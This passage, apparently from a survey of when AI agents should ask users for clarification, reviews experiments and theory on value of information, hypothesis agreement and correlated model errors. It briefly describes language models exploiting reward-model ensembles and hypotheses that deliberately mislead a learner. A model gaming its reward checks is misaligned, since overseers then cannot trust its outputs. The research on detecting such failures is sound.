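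The experiment used 84 tasks with some of the original information removed from the instructions. The agent received the missing information while it was working, in a message that read like an afterthought from the user. The message arrived 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through, based on how many actions the same model took with full instructions. The agents couldn't ask questions, so their skill at asking didn't affect the results. Each agent also did the tasks with full instructions from the start and with the information missing throughout. The experiment included more than 6,000 runs across four models from late 2025, one of which was tested on only some of the tasks.

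The table gives the probability of at least one success in three attempts on two of the three benchmarks. MCP-Atlas has short tasks that use software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro has repairs to real code. If the *goal* is missing, the agent doesn't know exactly what to produce, and if an *input* is missing, it doesn't know where to find the data.

| Benchmark and missing information | Never supplied | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Full instructions |
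|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

On MCP-Atlas, an agent that learned the goal 10% of the way through a task got nearly all the benefit of full instructions, but one that learned it at 30% got only a quarter. In one task, the user wanted data for a spreadsheet, but all the models assumed a format meant for programs. By the halfway point, two of the three models had built their work around that format and had to throw away three to five actions.

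Gulati and colleagues explain this with a bound. If a fraction C of the work so far depends on the missing information, the answer is worth at most 1 − C times what it was worth at the start, because the agent can't undo that work. The bound seems too pessimistic for code, which is easy to rewrite. On SWE-Bench Pro, learning the goal 90% of the way through still gave about two thirds of the full benefit. Some of those repairs took only one action, though, so the five timings were identical for them.

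Two of their conclusions are stronger than the data support. They report that input information stays useful until about halfway, but on MCP-Atlas most of its benefit was gone by 30%. They also state that any answer after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than never asking. That happened in a few cases, such as when a missing input was supplied at 90% on MCP-Atlas, but late answers nearly always helped on SWE-Bench Pro. The numbers are noisy, since each row of the table is based on only 18 to 28 task-model pairs.

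In another 300 sessions, three of the models could ask questions on their own initiative, and their prompts included a notice that information might be missing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues conclude that the models ask about goals too late. That may well be right, but these sessions used the third benchmark, a set of difficult office tasks on which supplying the goal made no clear difference at any point.

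The agents in the main experiment also guessed and carried on. An agent that started with the steps shared by every plausible goal would probably lose less by waiting.

An agent can ask early without stopping work. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model an agent that can send a question and then continue with anything that doesn't depend on the answer. They show that having more independent work can be a reason to ask *sooner*, because the person can reply while the agent is busy. Suppose the agent has five hours of such work, and in any given hour there is a 20% chance that the person is available to answer. If the agent asks after finishing that work, it waits five hours on average for an answer. If it asks at the start, it waits only about 1.6 hours on average after finishing. If Alice could read messages at the office, the robot should send its question about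 the filling before it starts on the crust.

It is still better to postpone a question that may turn out to be unnecessary. In this model the agent can withdraw a question if it finds the answer first, but sending the question has already interrupted the person. The best time to ask also depends on which other agents are waiting. Wang and colleagues prove that when several agents share one person, no ranking based on each agent's situation alone gives the best order for answering their questions.

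### Finding out without asking

Often the system can get the answer without asking the user. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 19,022 steps from τ-bench, a simulation of customer service for shops and airlines. In those steps, 89.1% of the missing information concerned the world, such as whether a booking allowed changes, and the other 10.9% concerned what the user wanted. Customer service agents have databases to consult, so the share concerning the world would probably be lower for an assistant that helps someone write a speech.

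Their method decides where to look by comparing actions. It generates several interpretations of the user's goal and estimates which action should come next under each. It then splits the total uncertainty about the next action into two parts:

- the disagreement between interpretations, which is a reason to ask the user
- the average uncertainty that remains within each interpretation, which is a reason to check the facts

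Suppose a customer asks for a "later" flight, which could mean later that day or on a later date. If each meaning clearly calls for a different next action, there is one bit of disagreement and no remaining uncertainty, so the agent should ask the customer which they meant. If the same two actions seem equally good under both meanings because the agent hasn't read the fare rules, there is no disagreement and one bit of remaining uncertainty, so it should read the rules. Total uncertainty is one bit in both cases. If disagreement and remaining uncertainty are both high, the agent asks the customer first, because the answer may change what it needs to look up.

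This is close to the action-agreement rule, and in tests it completed more tasks in fewer steps than earlier methods. But it compares only the next action, so it would let an agent recycle the blender box. It also ignores the stakes.

In *Before Agents Decide*, Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026) use the term *epistemic actions* for steps that improve the evidence instead of advancing the task. An agent can acquire new evidence, rearrange existing evidence to make the important part easier to see, or probe something and observe how it reacts. They argue that a rule for choosing the most valuable action doesn't help if the designers never gave the agent a useful action to choose.

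In the example of the jug that almost certainly held water but might have held solvent, a perfect answer was worth about 0.5 and the penalty for asking was 1. If the assistant could reliably detect solvent by putting a drop on a scrap of plastic, with a penalty of 0.1, the test would be well worth doing. The assistant could then avoid both the interruption and the small chance of disaster.

But searching has diminishing returns. In the model by Wang and colleagues, an agent doesn't know whether the answer is in its records. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it is, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 25% chance of success. After one failure, the next has a 17% chance, and after two, 10%. Each failure makes it more likely that there is nothing to find, so at some point the agent should give up and ask.

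A question may also be unnecessary when the system can undo a step. In one version of Zhang and colleagues' building, a user may not mind an open door as long as the robot closes it again. Closing it takes only one extra step, so asking whether the robot may leave it open could save very little, and the robot does better to ask about the carpet. This depends on the step staying reversible for long enough. The assistant can take the blender box back out of the recycling only until the next collection.

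### What the system doesn't learn

Skipping a question leaves the disagreement unresolved, and it may matter later. In the theatre ticket example, an answer was worth 0.3 and the penalty for asking was 0.5, so the assistant threw the ticket away without asking. If another ticket turns up every week, the assistant repeats the calculation each time and never asks. But a single answer about whether the owner is sentimental would settle all the later cases, and over a year it would be worth about 16. Two tickets would have been enough to justify the question. The value of information should therefore include every decision that the answer is likely to improve.

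The assistant can't make up for this through experience alone. If the owner never looks in the bin, a year of binning tickets without a complaint is no evidence of what the owner wants. The assistant would be making a serious mistake if it concluded that the owner is indifferent and dropped the other hypotheses, because the next item might be a pressed flower. A system that acts without asking has to keep every hypothesis it had before.

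Methods that learn only what affects behaviour, such as Ellis and colleagues' method, carry the same risk. If the robot later gets a different job, it may have learned little from its earlier questions that helps with the preferences that now matter. There seems to be hardly any direct evidence on how serious this problem is in practice.

It would help if the system kept a list of the disagreements it had skipped and the situations in which each would matter. It could then ask when one of those situations became likely, or when the owner was free. Shah's robot can safely wait for news from Mars only if it gets enough warning to ask. If the owner is about to leave for a month, the assistant should ask now about anything likely to come up while they are away.

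## How much usefulness is recovered

The action-agreement rule saves a question only when the system acts without asking, so its usefulness depends first on the *act rate*, the share of novel inputs on which this happens. In the dining table case the act rate was three in four, whereas the novelty rule asked about everything. Khani and colleagues' system had to be sure of the output itself and still gave full answers to 59% of its test questions. Neither figure would carry over to another task, because the act rate depends on both the inputs and how the designers set up the system.

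### What determines the act rate

Suppose that each hypothesis supports the leading action on a novel input with probability 0.95, independently of the others. Ten hypotheses then all support it 60% of the time, and a hundred do so only 0.6% of the time. With a hundred hypotheses, the system could act on 90% of novel inputs only if each hypothesis supported the leading action 99.9% of the time.

Real hypotheses are rarely independent. If the hundred are ten groups of near-copies, the act rate goes back up to about 60%, so the variety of hypotheses matters more than their number. A system can therefore get a high act rate just by holding many versions of one idea, as ordinary ensembles tend to do.

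A looser tolerance also raises the act rate, sometimes by a lot, but each act can then lose more. If it increases each hypothesis's chance of endorsing the action from 95% to 99%, a hundred independent hypotheses all endorse it 37% of the time instead of 0.6%.

The assistant can usually avoid more questions when its choice of actions is coarse. The foreign coin could be worth 3, 5 or 8 without prompting a question because the assistant only had to bin it or keep it. Suppose a dealer offers 5 for it. After the clutter penalty, keeping the coin is worth 1, 3 or 6, so the indifferent and thrifty owners would sell it and the sentimental one would keep it. At a tolerance of 0.1, the assistant now has to ask. But an extra option can also prevent a question if it is a good compromise. In Troffaes's coin bets, only the compromise bet was acceptable throughout the range at a tolerance of 0.55, and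 without it the system would have had to ask.

The act rate is highest when some easy action does no harm under any hypothesis. Suppose the assistant can put any item in a spare drawer, which is always 0.9 worse than the best choice. With a tolerance of 1, it can put everything there and never ask. Its act rate is then 100%, but it has hardly tidied up. If each question carries a loss of 1, asking about 100 new items loses 100, and putting them all in the drawer loses 90. An assistant that asks about 25 of the items and handles the other 75 with an average regret of 0.2 loses only 40, though its act rate is 75%.

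### A hypothesis against every action

The most serious objection to the rule concerns very large sets of hypotheses. Any hypothesis that fits the assistant's observations will still fit them if it gains an exception for something the assistant has never seen. For example, the owner might throw away napkins and empty packets, keep keys and phones, and either treasure paper crowns or hate the sight of them. The assistant can't rule out either exception because it has never seen the owner deal with a paper crown.

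If the set includes every exception of this kind, then for each possible action on a novel input, some hypothesis consistent with the data implies that the action is wrong. The rule then asks about everything unfamiliar, as the novelty rule does. Each answer hardly helps with other inputs, because learning about crowns eliminates only the exceptions about crowns.

Going with the majority isn't safe either. A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post that introduced the imitation method of Cohen and colleagues, gives an example, to which we add numbers here. Suppose there are 1,000 hypotheses and 1,000 risky decisions. On each decision, 999 hypotheses support one action and the other predicts that it would be catastrophic. The outlier is a different hypothesis each time, and its prediction is wrong on 999 of the decisions. On the remaining decision, the outlier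 is the true hypothesis and the majority's action is catastrophic.

The learner can't tell that decision from the rest, so it has to keep asking until the decision has passed. Each answer before then eliminates only one hypothesis. If the dangerous decision comes last, the learner needs 999 questions. In general, the number of questions can be as large as 1/p, where p is the prior probability of the true hypothesis. The commenter puts that probability below 2^(−10^14) for a model of a human being, in which case the learner could need more than 2^(10^14) questions.

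Cohen and colleagues' method has the same difficulty. Their cutoff α has to be well below p, the prior probability of the true hypothesis, and their limit on the number of questions then grows with roughly the fourth power of 1/p. If p is ten times smaller, the limit is about 10,000 times as large. They give no general guidance on estimating p.

In the discussion, the post's author replies that the example is far-fetched because real observations eliminate many wrong hypotheses at once. If the first observation were a paragraph of text, the author would expect it to rule out at least half of the wrong models that started out more probable than the truth. The number of questions would then grow only with the logarithm of 1/p. This seems right early in learning, but it is less convincing later, when the remaining hypotheses have all predicted every observation correctly so far.

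### Leaving out implausible hypotheses

Dropping hypotheses below some level of plausibility can stop exotic exceptions from blocking every action. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with such a cutoff, their agent's probability of asking tends to zero over time. They also prove that as the threshold β approaches 1 and the agent keeps more hypotheses, it becomes almost certain that the agent never takes an action its mentor would never take. These results describe the long run and don't limit how many questions the agent asks along the way.

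Another commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* proposes a cutoff that does give a number. The proposal makes two assumptions about the prior probabilities. The true hypothesis has a probability of at least δ, and all the hypotheses that might deliberately mislead the system have a combined probability of at most ε (which here has nothing to do with tolerance). For a choice between two actions, the method goes as follows:

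1. Discard every hypothesis with a prior probability below δ.
2. Add up the prior probabilities of the remaining hypotheses that recommend each action.
3. Act if one action leads by more than ε, or if nobody recommends the other. Otherwise ask, and eliminate the hypotheses that were wrong.

On these assumptions, a lead of more than ε is safe because the misleading hypotheses are too few to produce it. While the total remaining probability is much larger than ε, the system asks only if the two sides are nearly equal, so each answer eliminates about half of the total. After roughly log(1/ε) questions, the total falls to about ε. At most ε/δ hypotheses can then remain, and each further question eliminates at least one.

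If ε is one in a thousand and δ is one in a million, this takes about 1,010 questions. Requiring unanimity among a million equally likely hypotheses could take 999,999 questions.

The saving depends on the ratio ε/δ, which nobody knows how to measure. The first commenter accepts the argument for people who behave predictably, but thinks there is a significant chance that the ratio is 2^100 (about 10^30) or more. They also worry that running all the hypotheses could multiply the computation by a similar factor, and that many systems might stop to ask at the same moment. The method also no longer requires unanimity, so it can take an action that a sensible hypothesis indicates is bad if other hypotheses outweigh it. Any cutoff can also discard the true hypothesis if it initially looked unlikely.

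A different reply is to restrict the hypotheses to a structured class, so that an answer about one case also settles others. This is why Cohen and colleagues' simulated travel agent needed so little help despite the half a million hypotheses about her. Each hypothesis consists of 12 features, four for each of three clients, and each feature has three settings. One setting of the Michelin-star feature, for example, means that the client always wants a starred restaurant. If the agent recommends a restaurant without a star to that client even once, she rules out a third of the hypotheses.

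Caution still made the imitator less useful in that simulation. After 1,000 time steps, one recommendation had a true probability of 0.22. The imitator still had a hypothesis that put the probability at 0.11, so it made that recommendation on its own only half as often as it should have. The hypotheses were also designed to have the right structure. None of them could have described a client who wanted a different kind of restaurant on her birthday.

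### When questions can become rare

Plaut and colleagues show how much this restriction matters. In each round of their model, an agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent's overall chance is the product of these chances across all rounds. The agent never observes the chances, so it can learn only by asking. Its regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own.

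Their negative theorem shows that if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the worst-case regret tends to 1, its highest possible value, which means near-certain catastrophe. This holds even though the agent can generalize from similar inputs, and even if it knows all the inputs in advance.

The proof uses inputs between 0 and 1 and divides this range into equal sections. Each section has one safe action and one risky one, and knowing which is safe in one section reveals nothing about the others. The risky action is harmless at the edges of a section and most dangerous in the middle. Suppose there are a million rounds, 1,000 questions and 20,000 sections, and L, which limits how quickly the risk can change between similar inputs, is 1. The agent can ask about at most 5% of the sections. In the others it can only guess, so it takes about 475,000 risky actions.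 Each has an average risk of 1 in 80,000, which gives the agent about a 0.3% chance of surviving them all.

The number of sections matters because the agent could ask about all of them if there were too few. But with one section per round, each mistake would carry so little risk that an agent that was always wrong would still have at least a 61% chance of surviving.

This theorem formalizes the objection about large sets of hypotheses. The mentor's policy can be any pattern of safe actions across the sections, so every guess has an equally good hypothesis that contradicts it.

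The positive theorems require the mentor's policy to belong to a sufficiently simple known class. One measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs to which policies in the class can assign two actions in every possible combination. For example, rules of the form "stop if the temperature is above some limit" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule stops at 20 degrees and continues at 30. A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are drawn at random and aren't too concentrated on particular values. If an adversary can pick the exact inputs, the class needs a finite *Littlestone dimension*, a stricter condition.

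Under either assumption, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose total regret and rate of asking both tend to zero. It keeps a weight for each of a finite number of policies that approximate the class. Occasionally, at random times, it asks the mentor and reduces the weight of every policy that would have acted differently. Otherwise it picks a policy with probability proportional to its weight. It takes the action that policy recommends if it has a record of the mentor taking that action in a similar case, and asks the mentor if it doesn't.

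The weights keep the number of mistakes low, and the check for similar cases limits how bad each mistake can be. The algorithm is closer to the novelty rule than to the action-agreement rule, because it doesn't look for an action that several hypotheses accept. But it judges familiarity separately for each action, so it can ask about a familiar-looking input if the mentor never took the action it is considering in a similar case.

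The rate of questions tends to zero, but it can do so very slowly. If n numbers describe each input, the upper limit on the rate shrinks like T^(−1/(4n+2)) over T rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. The limit takes about a million rounds to fall to a tenth when n = 1, and about 10^42 rounds when n = 10. The algorithm may do better in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a household robot with dozens of sensors would ever stop asking questions.

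The model also covers only avoiding catastrophe, which an agent can often do without being useful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that have to earn rewards in a world where their actions have permanent effects. Without help, such an agent can't be sure of doing well, because an action it has never tried could lead to high or low rewards forever, and the only way to find out is to take it. With a mentor, the agent's average reward approaches what the mentor would have earned from the same start, and the rate of questions again tends to zero.

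The few earlier results of this kind assumed a finite number of situations, so an agent that ran long enough could ask about every one. Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many, which is more realistic because a deployed agent will rarely see exactly the same situation twice. Their guarantee weakens rapidly as the number of values needed to describe each situation grows.

### Guessing games, flights and shopping

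Theory suggests that questions can become rare under favourable conditions. Two studies from 2026 measured how many questions language-model agents could avoid asking. Both studies used the value of information rather than the action-agreement rule.

Dong and colleagues had a language model put probabilities on the possible answers, simulate the user's reply to several candidate questions, and ask the best one only if it was worth more than a set price. They tested this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks:

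- guessing which of 100 animals the user has in mind, worth 1 point
- diagnosing one of 15 conditions from real patient histories, worth 10 points
- choosing one of three flights for a user after seeing five of that user's earlier choices
- buying a product after the researchers removed details from the request, so that "a red Adidas t-shirt, size medium" might become "a t-shirt"

The alternatives were never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide when it was ready, and asking until the model's stated confidence reached a threshold. Dong and colleagues tried several settings for the fixed number and the threshold and compared their method with the best. By their count, it did at least as well in 18 of 20 conditions.

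The next table gives the results for GPT-4.1 on the first two tasks. The scores combine ten animal games with one diagnosis and subtract a penalty for asking questions.

| Method | Animals right | Diagnoses right | Questions per animal | Questions per diagnosis | Score at a price of 0.01 | Score at a price of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 1% | 6% | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Model decides | 68% | 53% | 17.8 | 6.3 | 10.26 | 2.89 |
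| 90% confidence | 59% | 65% | 8.5 | 6.5 | 11.49 | 7.84 |
| Up to 10 questions | 60% | 78% | 10 | 10 | 12.70 | 8.30 |
| Up to 20 questions (10 for diagnoses) | 87% | 78% | 20 | 10 | 14.40 | 6.00 |
| Value of information, price set to 0.01 | 76% | 78% | 11.8 | 8.1 | 14.14 | 9.10 |
| Value of information, price set to 0.05 | 74% | 78% | 11.5 | 8.0 | 13.97 | 9.07 |

On the flight task, GPT-4.1 did as well with an average of 1.5 well-chosen questions as with a fixed four. Two examples show how the stakes affected when the agent stopped asking. In an animal game, the agent that weighed the value of more information stopped after eight questions and correctly guessed an alpaca, although it was only 55% confident. The confidence method went on to a seventeenth question. With a patient, the confidence method stopped after nine questions at 90% confidence and wrongly diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome,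 while the other agent kept asking and correctly diagnosed constipation.

The evidence is a little weaker than "18 of 20" suggests. At the lower price, simply asking 20 questions scored slightly higher than the method, which also lost narrowly in a few other published results, such as shopping at a price of 0.05. Raising the price also didn't always reduce the number of questions much. When it rose from 0.01 to 0.05, Gemini asked half as many questions about animals, but GPT-4.1 asked about the same number.

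Gemini asked too many questions when the penalty for asking was high. At a penalty of 0.20 per question, the agent scored −0.96, whereas never asking scored 0. With accurate probabilities, asking only when an answer is worth the penalty does at least as well on average as acting at once, so the agent must have overestimated what some answers were worth.

### Ambiguous questions and household chores

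Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested a similar method, REVOIR, on questions with several reasonable meanings. For example, the answer to who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street* depends on whether the user means the 1947 film or the 1994 remake. REVOIR lists five things the user might mean, gives each a weight, and uses the weights to estimate whether a question is worth asking. The researchers set the burden of a question with a word budget, and messages within the budget carried no penalty. A second model played the user, and a third graded the answers from 0 to 1.

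The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. In one version of the test, the first answer was final, and in the other the user could correct it.

| Method | Questions, first answer final | Grade | Questions plus corrections, if the user can correct | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| Model decides | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |
| Ask until fairly certain | 3.9 | 0.522 | 11.9 | 0.541 |
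| Information gain, largest budget | 9.1 | 0.536 | 10.2 | 0.556 |
| REVOIR, smallest budget | 1.9 | 0.537 | 2.2 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, largest budget | 5.6 | 0.553 | 3.9 | 0.562 |

An agent that was given the right answer and only had to put it into words scored 0.619. Asking two questions therefore recovered about a third of the score lost to ambiguity, and asking nearly six recovered almost half. With GPT-5.4-mini, the two methods that aimed only to reduce uncertainty got similar grades to REVOIR, with the one based on information gain slightly ahead, but they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

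When the user could correct a bad answer, REVOIR asked about half as many questions and relied on corrections for the rest. This reduced total interruptions at all but the smallest budget. Every other method that asked questions interrupted the user more than before, even though asking first had become less valuable.

The researchers also varied how much the comparison agents, which decided for themselves whether to ask, reasoned. These agents asked very few questions above a low level of effort, and their answers improved only slightly and unevenly. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the models used the extra reasoning to write a better answer rather than to check whether they had understood the question.

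Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite got better grades by answering at once, with some reasoning, than with any of the methods that asked questions. When asked about Santa, it listed the actors from four versions of the story. That list is acceptable whichever version the user means, so under the action-agreement rule there is no need to ask. The grading didn't penalize length, so the list may have scored better than it would with someone who wanted a single name. But if a slightly longer answer is only a minor nuisance, listing the possibilities is a safe action that places little burden on the user, and such actions raise the act rate.

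The largest reduction in questions came in the other test, a text simulation of household cooking. The user has hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first, and the score is the share of them that the agent satisfies. Using Llama 3.1 70B without descriptions of other users to learn from, REVOIR satisfied about 50%. An agent that always asked satisfied virtually the same share but asked about eleven times as many questions. With those descriptions, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59%, while a model trained specifically to ask good questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR.

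REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, while the other agents could ask along the way, so the comparison was somewhat unfair to it. Getting the same result with fewer questions is a gain, but the result still wasn't good, because REVOIR missed more than 40% of the preferences.

### Tests of agreement itself

Both studies used simulated users. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues checked theirs against nine people, who agreed with it about whether an answer was satisfactory in 72 of 89 conversations. However, they agreed with only 8 of its 18 rejections, so real users may need to clarify or correct things less often than the simulation suggests. REVOIR still did well when the simulated user dismissed a fifth of its questions with replies like "Just go with your best guess".

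Both methods also weigh expected value and don't require the hypotheses to agree. They would throw away the theatre ticket and pour out the jug that might hold solvent, where the action-agreement rule would ask. If the tolerance equals the value lost by asking a question, the action-agreement rule never skips a question worth asking, so with the same hypotheses and accurate calculations it can't have a higher act rate than these methods. Their savings are therefore an upper limit on the rule's, and the gap depends on how often an unlikely hypothesis makes the rule ask when these methods would act.

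No published experiment seems to have measured the rule's act rate on inputs that are clearly unlike the training data. Javdani and colleagues showed that stopping early saves questions, but their learner already knew every film it might be asked about. The requests in the two 2026 studies were ambiguous but not especially unfamiliar, and neither study included an agent that asked only about unfamiliar inputs.

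The travel agent simulation is still the closest thing to a direct test. In it, the imitator handled about 96% of the requests itself and no client left. The imitator compares the probabilities that hypotheses assign to actions, which is close to the rule, but it ignores the stakes, and every client was there from the start. Cohen and colleagues also describe experiments by Menda and colleagues (2019), whose system hands control back to a human demonstrator when an ensemble of imitators disagrees enough about what to do. Handing back control made the system more robust, but it asked for a lot of help, and the environment restarted after each attempt.

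## When the hypotheses agree and are all wrong

A high act rate is useful only if the actions are right. Under the action-agreement rule, the system asks a question only when its hypotheses conflict, so the rule gives no protection against a *false agreement*, where every hypothesis the system holds supports an action that is wrong. This can happen because the correct hypothesis was never in the set, or because the hypotheses are so alike that they contain the same errors. It can also happen because the system searched through many actions until it found one that all the hypotheses wrongly support.

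### The correct hypothesis is missing

In the bar example, the learner considers six pairings of instigator and peacemaker among Ann, Bob and Carl. Suppose none of the six is right, because Ann and Bob dislike each other and fight whenever both are there, and Carl makes no difference.

If Ann and Bob come without Carl, the six hypotheses disagree, so the learner answers "I don't know" and sees a fight. Only two hypotheses fit this result, and in both Carl is the peacemaker. They agree on every group of two or more, so the learner never asks about such a group again. Whenever all three come, it predicts no fight, but one breaks out.

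The enumeration algorithm can detect that every hypothesis on its list is wrong only when the list is empty, which never happens here. In the KWIK game, the learner sees the true output only after saying "I don't know", and it says that only when its hypotheses disagree. If the output is yes or no, each answer was then predicted by at least one hypothesis, so at least one stays on the list. A learner that also saw the true output after its own predictions would empty the list the first time all three came in together, but only by making a wrong prediction.

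Taylor and colleagues want a learner to notice when the world contains patterns that none of its hypotheses can model well, and to flag the predictions this affects. In *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, Szita and Szepesvári (2011) took a step toward this with a version of KWIK in which even the best hypothesis may be somewhat wrong. They show that an efficient model learner in this version still leads to an efficient system for learning from rewards. However, learning can be substantially slower, even for simple problems.

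According to Taylor and colleagues, the number of labels the user has to provide may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even if every hypothesis is a weighted sum. If an exact rule with 30 unknown weights exists and the labels have no noise, a learner needs at most 30 labels, because it can work out the label of any input that is a combination of earlier ones. If the number of labels instead doubled with each dimension, 30 dimensions would require about a billion.

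### Consequences that no hypothesis represents

Sometimes one of the hypotheses is right about what the owner wants, but all of them leave out an effect of the action. Suppose the jar of sauce on the dining table contains onions, which are poisonous to dogs, and the owner's dog raids the bin. The three hypotheses about the owner assign values to the jar and to clutter, but none includes the dog, so binning the jar has no regret under any of them.

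Let the true value of action a be U(a, h) − s(a), where s(a) is a harm that every hypothesis omits. The system calculates all its regrets from U alone, so comparing hypotheses can't reveal s(a), however large it is.

Both simpler rules would have made the assistant ask about the jar, and the owner might then have mentioned the dog. People sometimes mention something important when answering a question about an unimportant detail, so some of the questions the action-agreement rule skips would have had some use.

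Taylor and colleagues give a larger example, a system that plans the search for a cure for Parkinson's disease. Its operators might approve of a plan to rent computers and search through possible remedies, but not of a plan to spread robotic laboratories that run experiments quickly and do great damage to the biosphere. If the hypotheses differ only about how fast each plan would find a cure, the laboratories could rank highest under all of them. The robot that Zhang and colleagues sent to turn off a switch is safer in this respect, because it treats anything it has no permission to change as forbidden. But it can do this only for features it represents, such as carpets and doors.

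### Hypotheses that share their mistakes

Ensembles tend to contain near-copies of one idea, which raises the act rate and makes false agreement more likely. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Helping or Herding?* with reward models, networks that score a language model's answers by how much people would probably like them. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models from five pretraining runs that differed only in random seed, with five fine-tuning runs from each.

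The 25 models were about equally accurate on familiar data but diverged on other answers. Two models from different pretraining runs disagreed on the best of 16 answers more than half the time, so comparing them does catch some mistakes. In a summarization test, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat those of the original system 85.3% of the time on average. An ensemble from one pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and an ensemble from five runs raised it to 90%.

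When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a language model to score well with the ensemble, however, it developed habits that all the members approved of:

- The share of a chat assistant's answers in the form of a list rose to roughly 50%, compared with about 8% in the training data.
- Summaries became twice as long.
- When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became short and left out numbers.

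Their explanation is that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. This is a serious weakness for a rule meant to decide when to ask about novel inputs.

Ensembles work much better when their members make different mistakes. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) reports that single reward networks in a small artificial environment gave spuriously high rewards to situations outside the training data. Using an ensemble of five networks lowered these rewards and eliminated the failures they had caused.

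Using models from different companies can add variety, but the models may still make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the errors of over 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures, so the problem may get worse as models improve.

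Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, comes closest to measuring false agreement directly. Nine language models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli compared their answers on 1,000 pairs of sentences with the majority view of 100 people. If k judges have an average correlation of r between their errors, they carry about as much information as

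k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent judges. Here r was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2. With the same correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than 1/r, or about 2.6.

All nine models gave the same answer for 319 of the 1,000 pairs, and that answer was right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges, each as accurate as these models, would have been right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed. A system that acted only when all nine models agreed would have been wrong on 29 of those 319 pairs, which is still a much lower error rate than the 28% from following the majority on every pair. Kohli deliberately included many pairs that people disagree about, so some of the 29 "errors" may be reasonable readings.

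*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* gives a similar picture for legal questions.

In this 2026 benchmark, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. But all 15 were wrong on only 1.6% of the questions. Requiring unanimity would therefore have referred most of the majority's mistakes to a person, along with many questions the majority got right.

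Low correlation between each pair of hypotheses' errors doesn't rule out false agreement either. Suppose each of three hypotheses is wrong half the time and no two have correlated errors. If all three are independent, they are all wrong one time in eight. But if the third is wrong exactly when the other two are both right or both wrong, every pair is still uncorrelated and all three are wrong one time in four. Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that pairwise correlations can't determine how often all the models fail together.

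Chen also measured this with 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the maths problems, whereas a standard statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The estimate rests on just 17 problems, and faults in the answer key or the grading would look the same as shared errors. The models may also have given different wrong answers, in which case a system that compared their answers would have asked.

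Models also tend to make similar errors when forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three leading models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. By Kohli's formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

A system can't find an error that all its hypotheses share by studying their scores. If every hypothesis overrates an action by 5 points, the scores are the same as if the action really were 5 points better. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a general version of this and conclude that finding such errors requires an outside check or further assumptions.

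### Training hypotheses to disagree

Developers can make shared mistakes less likely by training models to fit the same data in different ways. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) do this in *Agree to Disagree* with a method called D-BAT, which trains one model at a time. They train the first model normally, then train a second to label the training data correctly while penalizing it for agreeing with the first on a separate set of unlabelled images. If the first model relies on colour, the second has to rely on something else that also explains the training labels, such as shape.

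In one test, each digit from 0 to 9 had its own colour in the training data, so all the handwritten 1s were pink and all the 5s were orange. The test digits had random colours. A normally trained model got 12.3% of them right, barely better than guessing. The better of the two D-BAT models got 90.2%.

D-BAT also reduced unwarranted confidence. Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles on images from five categories and tested them on images from others. Ordinary ensembles often gave one of the five categories a probability above 90%, while the D-BAT ensembles mostly gave probabilities below 70%.

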